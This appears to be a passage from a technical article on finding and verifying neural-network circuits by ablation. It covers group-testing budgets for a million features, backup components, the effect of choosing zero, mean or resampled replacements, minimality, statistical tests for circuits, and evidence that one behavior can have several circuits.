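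For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, P was the three name mover heads, which left 141 candidates and required 284 evaluations. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94. The best method that used only the intact model, a gradient estimate, reached 0.67, and single ablation reached 0.60. Even at 0.94, about eight of the 133 other heads rank above a given backup on average, compared with about 45 for the gradient estimate. Measuring effects only after removing P reached at most 0.77, because heads that already mattered before the removal also rank highly.

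The method needs the right starting set. Replacing the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The evidence from other circuits is also weaker. The growth score's rank correlation with each head's measured contribution to the repair was positive in 11 of 12 tests on separate prompts, but the average correlation was only 0.12. When used to complete circuits in eight other models, the method beat a random choice of heads in all eight, but beat each model's next-strongest heads of the relevant kind in only five.

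For a million features, exact conditional co-ablation on 64 prompt pairs would take about 128 million passes, twice as many as the one-at-a-time sweep. There are two promising ways to reduce the number of passes. One is to calculate gradient estimates before and after removing P and rank components by the difference. This scored 0.938 in the same GPT-2 experiment, almost as well as exact ablation. The other is to remove P and run binary splitting on everything else, because the backups of P then have detectable effects of their own. Neither approach helps with components like the four neurons, which have no primary to remove first.

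### Cost, assumptions and reach

The table extends each method's published formula to a million features, far more than anyone has tried. The calculation for Erginbas and colleagues' method assumes ten backup pairs and a constant factor of one.

| Method | Tests for a million features | What it assumes | Largest search described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Möbius search | about 1,100 | exact scores, no terms that sum to zero | 3,719 circuit elements |
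| SPEX | about 77,000 | few large Fourier terms, half the components ablated | about 1,000 inputs |
| ProxySPEX | 40 to 160 million | hierarchy, half the components ablated | 50,000 training images |
| Conditional co-ablation | about 2 million | a known primary set | 141 attention heads |

The ProxySPEX figures come from the language experiments, which used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n masks. That range rests on the assumption that the number of important terms grows with the number of inputs, so a model with very few important terms might need far fewer masks. The search among 50,000 training images used only 300,000.

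Before using any of these methods, an experimenter can check whether an additive model is good enough. Erramilli proposes fitting one first, testing it on new interventions, and adding interactions only if they reliably reduce the remaining error. In the name-completion task, the most useful of three interactions between groups of heads was the one between the name movers and the negative name movers. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, a rescaled additive model explained 98.3 percent of the variance on new interventions, and adding pairwise interactions brought no detectable improvement.

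An additive model can fit results from sparse masks well and still miss a backup pair. Suppose 20 features each lower the score by 1 when ablated, and another pair lowers it by 1 only when both members are ablated. With 5 percent of features ablated, an additive model that omits the pair still explains more than 99.7 percent of the variance. The test masks therefore need to ablate at least as large a share of the model as the removals the experimenter wants to predict.

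## What would it take to verify millions of features, and what would the result establish?

In the running example, the counting bound is 338 yes-or-no tests. Running each test on 64 prompt pairs would take about 22,000 forward passes, compared with 64 million for testing every feature separately. A real search would need more than 22,000, because the bound assumes that groups can be any size, every result is correct and no feature has a backup. Dropping these assumptions one at a time gives a more realistic estimate.

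### A budget for one behavior

Ablating more than 30,000 features at once may stop the model from working normally, so we limit groups to 4,096. Binary splitting then takes up to 505 tests. If 10 percent of results are wrong, each test provides at most 0.531 bits of information, so we estimate 505/0.531, or about 951 tests. This is probably too low, because errors on a fixed set of prompts are unlikely to be independent.

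To find backups of the features already found, we can remove the known features and search again, but removing all 20 might leave no behavior to measure. If we instead remove five at a time, keep the other 15 intact and search the rest of the dictionary, we need four more searches, each starting with tests of 245 groups. If these searches find ten backups in total and each backup takes 13 tests to isolate, they add 4 × 245 + 10 × 13 = 1,110 tests, or about 2,090 after allowing for errors.

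The 64 prompt pairs may share a quirk, so we repeat everything on a second set of 64. Suppose the searches return 220 features, of which 30 are genuine. Ablating each of the 220 on 64 new prompt pairs with three kinds of replacement (zeros, averages and values from the other prompt) takes 220 × 3 × 64 = 42,240 passes. We check candidates from the backup searches with the same five features removed. Testing all 435 pairs of the 30 genuine features then takes another 27,840 passes and shows which feature backs up which.

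| Step | Passes added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound, 338 tests | 21,632 | 21,632 |
| Binary splitting from groups of 4,096, 505 tests | 10,688 | 32,320 |
| 10 percent of results wrong, 951 tests | 28,544 | 60,864 |
| Search for backups, 2,090 tests | 133,760 | 194,624 |
| Second set of 64 prompt pairs | 194,624 | 389,248 |
| Confirmation on new prompts | 70,080 | 459,328 |

The total is 21 times the counting bound but only 0.7 percent of the one-at-a-time sweep. At a hundred passes a second, it takes about 77 minutes. A better way of forming groups would save few passes, since the bound accounts for less than 5 percent of them. Most of the passes are used to look for backups and check that the results hold on other prompts.

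A search on this budget still misses pairs of features that back each other up so fully that removing either one alone has no effect, because it has no primary feature to remove. Finding those pairs takes about 22,000 random masks that each ablate 5 percent of the features, or another 1.4 million passes, which quadruples the total. These masks would probably still miss a redundant set of four, like the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, since only one mask in 160,000 ablates all four.

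### What makes the search smaller or larger

Skipping inactive features makes a one-at-a-time search much smaller. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used dictionaries with 425,984 features across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them (2.5 to 7.3 percent) differed between the two prompts of an example. Patching only those features, one at a time, on 64 examples takes 0.7 to 2 million passes instead of 27 million.

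Group tests gain much less from leaving out silent features. If only 50,000 of the million features were active, the counting bound would fall from 338 tests to 252. Groups would also have to contain fewer features, because the active ones cause the disruption. Binary splitting could still need 245 starting groups, now with about 204 active features each, and would take up to 425 tests instead of 505. Leaving out silent features is also riskier in a group search, because ablating one feature can switch on another that was silent on both prompts. A backup feature might switch on this way.

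Avoiding repeated computation also saves time. Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features one at a time on 20 cells, for a total of 81,300 ablated runs. Storing the clean activations and starting each run at the ablated layer cut the time from about 20 days to 17.7 hours on one Apple M2 Max chip. Even at that rate of 1.3 runs a second, 64 million runs would take about 19 months, while the runs budgeted above would take four days.

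If we test each feature separately at each of 20 token positions, a one-at-a-time sweep takes 20 times as many passes. The counting bound rises only from 338 to 424 tests if 20 of the 20 million feature-position combinations matter. Additional behaviors add more work because each needs its own prompts and search. A thousand behaviors would take 459 million passes, or 53 days at 100 passes a second, compared with about 20 years for one-at-a-time sweeps.

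Running more passes cannot recover what the dictionary leaves out, which was up to 35 percent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. An experimenter can add each layer's error term to the search as one more component, which takes only a few extra tests. But if an error term matters, we learn only that the behavior depends on something the dictionary failed to capture.

The ablation experiments discussed so far tested far fewer than a million components. MechaRule's shortlists had at most 100,000 coordinates, and the largest COAR experiment fitted 82,944 components with 200,000 masks. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits among up to 80,581 connections in Pythia models, and their full set of 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. The budget for a million features is therefore extrapolated by a factor of ten or more, and the biggest uncertainty is whether groups without a feature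 that drives the behavior would still reliably test negative.

### The answer depends on the replacement

A search's results also depend on what its ablations measure. Zeroing the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected in Qwen3-0.6B weakens the model's preference for the right capital city, but resampling them does not.

The group passes most of the usual checks. The sum of the single-neuron effects explains 99 percent of the variation across all 4,096 subsets. The result carries over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones, where the preference falls by 24 percent. The same neuron has the strongest effect on all ten original questions, even when the two answer options are swapped. That consistency hints at the problem, which is that these neurons can hardly carry information about Paris in particular. A typical neuron's activation is about 2.5 and varies by only about 0.12 between questions.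 A group search would report these neurons if it used zero ablation but reject them if it used resampling.

The two methods sometimes agree. In Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz chose neurons that affect the model's answers to two-step questions, and replacing their activations with values from other questions did about as much damage as setting them to zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the disagreement by separating two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried, but the new value can also mislead the rest of the model, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination the model never met in training. They call this second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the component's activation with the constant a that minimizes

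average over prompts of loss(model with the component fixed at a, intact model)

A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or random resampling must come from spoofing. Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in the name-completion task. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from patching in activations from a prompt with different names.

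| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 percent | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0 percent | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7 percent | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100 percent | 0.907 |

The shares are for the median component. If they held for the running example, a feature that lowers the score by 4.5 when set to zero would lower it by only 0.5 when set to the best constant, well below the threshold of 1.5. Finding that constant takes a separate optimization for each component or group, so this method suits confirmation better than search.

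The choice of replacement values can also change the size of the circuit that a search finds. ACDC, a widely used search method, removes a model's connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on the name-completion task with the same threshold and two kinds of replacement. The circuits averaged 353 connections with values from another prompt and 2,195 with zeros.

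### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

A set of components is necessary if the behavior fails when we ablate the set in an otherwise intact model. It is sufficient if the behavior persists when we ablate everything else. Group testing looks for necessary components, so finding 20 of them does not show that they are sufficient. We can check sufficiency with only 64 more passes, each with the other 999,980 features ablated. The set could easily fail this check, because the behavior may also depend on many features whose separate effects are below the threshold.

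Minimality is harder to establish, partly because it has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates four of them with a toy network of six parts. The network's inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six results with ⊕, and the duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit works if combining only its parts with ⊕ also gives x₂.

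| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | Checks for N parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some known part breaks it | all six parts | about log₂ N |
| Locally minimal | removing any one part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 | up to about N² |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 | about N, under monotonicity |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | part 1 | no efficient general method known |

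Testing one removal at a time isn't enough. For example, removing part 1, 2 or 3 alone breaks the circuit, but removing 2 and 3 together leaves part 1, which works by itself.

For a million features, the first kind takes about 20 checks and the second takes up to a trillion. The third takes about a million if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a form of monotonicity. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small violates a similar condition, since ablating all of the model's heads does less damage than ablating only those in the circuit.

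These questions are much easier to answer for a short list of features. If the 20 features are sufficient, testing all 1,048,576 subsets on 64 prompt pairs takes 67 million passes, about as many as the original sweep. If monotonicity holds, it is enough to remove each feature in turn, which takes 1,280 passes.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard these problems are in multilayer perceptrons, the simple networks that also form the MLP blocks of transformers. It proves that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The same is true of finding a small set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes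 the output. The difficulty remains in shallower networks, and when an approximately smallest circuit is acceptable. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem harder still. Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest that these are what methods such as ACDC find.

*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits (2020)* proves a stronger result for models of biological circuits, but its proof relies on those circuits being hard to simulate. A transformer's forward pass is easy to compute, so the proof does not directly apply to transformers.

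The hardness results don't contradict the small number of tests needed for group testing, because they cover the worst possible network, in which the parts may interact in any way. Binary splitting assumes that a few components have effects that remain visible inside a group. Adolfi and colleagues also find that checking whether any small subset of a given list of components can break the behavior scales well with the size of the network, as long as the list is short. This check is useful after a search.

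A circuit that works on sampled inputs may fail on very similar ones. Hadad and colleagues studied small image networks with verification software, which proves that a property holds for every input in a given range. On handwritten digits, an ordinary search took 0.3 seconds per circuit, but only 19 percent of its circuits stayed faithful under all slight changes to the image. The proven circuits took ten minutes each and were only a little larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models, so for a language model, we can only claim that a circuit is sufficient on the prompts tested.

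### Statistical tests for a finished circuit

Shi and colleagues proposed five statistical tests in 2024 to judge whether a circuit deserves the name. Three are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half the prompts. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues used, the circuit can win on anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score should be statistically unrelated to the original model's.
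- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the experimenter has added to the circuit.

Two circuits that researchers had built by hand into small transformers passed all three tests. The other four circuits were discovered in trained models. The one for repeating sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The name-completion and Greater-Than circuits, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections from the name-completion circuit and 50 percent from the Greater-Than circuit with little loss.

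The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. All four discovered circuits matched the model better than random circuits did, and the name-completion and Greater-Than circuits matched it better than even random circuits with 90 percent of the model's connections. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. For the running example, comparing the 20 features with 100 random sets in both ways would take 12,800 passes.

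Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence when there are few prompts, because a circuit passes unless the data show a difference. With 64 prompts and a 5 percent significance level, a circuit that scores below the model on 70 percent of prompts would still pass the equivalence test more than half the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this kind of error.

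Later work has found further gaps. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, by Niels and Iván, shows that a circuit can meet the formal criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality while containing a smaller circuit that also meets them. Makou and colleagues found that many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected, which can inflate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Certified Circuits* (2026) studies stability, because replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

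### Several circuits for one behavior

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits for the same behavior. They trained a mask over GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections so that the model could still do the name-completion task with every connection outside the mask zeroed. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each picks the right name on every test prompt. They share 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of their union, compared with about 46 expected by chance.

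After 20 such runs, only 11 connections were common to all the circuits, which averaged 99.6 percent accuracy. Chen and colleagues reduced these 11 to a chain of three that still gets 86.7 percent right with everything else at zero. The chain runs from the input through the first MLP block and head L10H7 to the output. They then removed its links from the full model:

| Links removed | Accuracy |
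|---|---|
| none | 100 percent |
| any one | 99.8 to 99.9 percent |
| any two | 31.3 to 31.6 percent |
| all three | 31.2 percent |

Testing the links one at a time would make all three seem unimportant. This is surprising, because cutting one link should be enough to block the chain. The links probably also matter through other routes.

Yavuz found alternative sets of neurons inside much smaller groups. Of the 28 two-step questions on which patching 12 neurons changed the model's answer, 17 had at least two separate subsets of those neurons that could each change it alone. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original preference was weak, but on only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. More subsets can change the answer when the preference is weak because a smaller effect is enough.

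Chen and colleagues conclude that a behavior has no single mechanism. They argue that a large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If they are right, any list of the parts that drive a behavior is one of many possible lists. Efficient designs also assume that only a few parts matter, and that assumption could fail. The 20 circuits together cover 7,382 connections, or 23 percent of the model's total. If all of those counted as parts that matter, Dorfman's pooling would save only about 13 percent of the tests.

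Makou and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from similar evidence. They used ACDC to extract circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, with prompts made of rarer or more common words. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits shared an average of 38.5 percent of their connections when they came from the same kind of words, and 36.6 percent when they came from different kinds. But connections that appeared for only one kind of word helped almost as much on the other kinds, and the connections common to most kinds recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. On this view, the circuits are interchangeable samples of one mechanism, and repeating the search and keeping the connections found in most runs gives a more stable answer.

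The number of circuits that pass a test also depends on how strict the test is. When Chen and colleagues used another mask-training method and required a circuit only to choose the right one of two names, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent. When they required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34 percent. Some of the alternative circuits therefore seem to exist because choosing between two names is an easy test to pass.

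The milder reading seems right for necessity, and the stronger one is more convincing for sufficiency. In the six-part toy network, part 1 is sufficient by itself, and so are parts 2 and 4 together. But whichever circuit we prefer, removing any one of parts 1 to 5 from the intact network breaks the output, while removing part 6 does not. Once an experimenter fixes the model, the prompts, the replacement and the threshold, there is only one list of components with a large enough effect, even though more than one circuit can be sufficient.

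In the running example, the claim "these 20 features drive the behavior" would narrow to "replacing any one of these 20 features with its value from the contrasting prompt changes the average score by more than 1.5 on both sets of 64 pairs." The backup features need a separate claim that names the features whose removal reveals their effect. Neither claim rules out that another set of features could produce the same behavior if the rest of the model were ablated.
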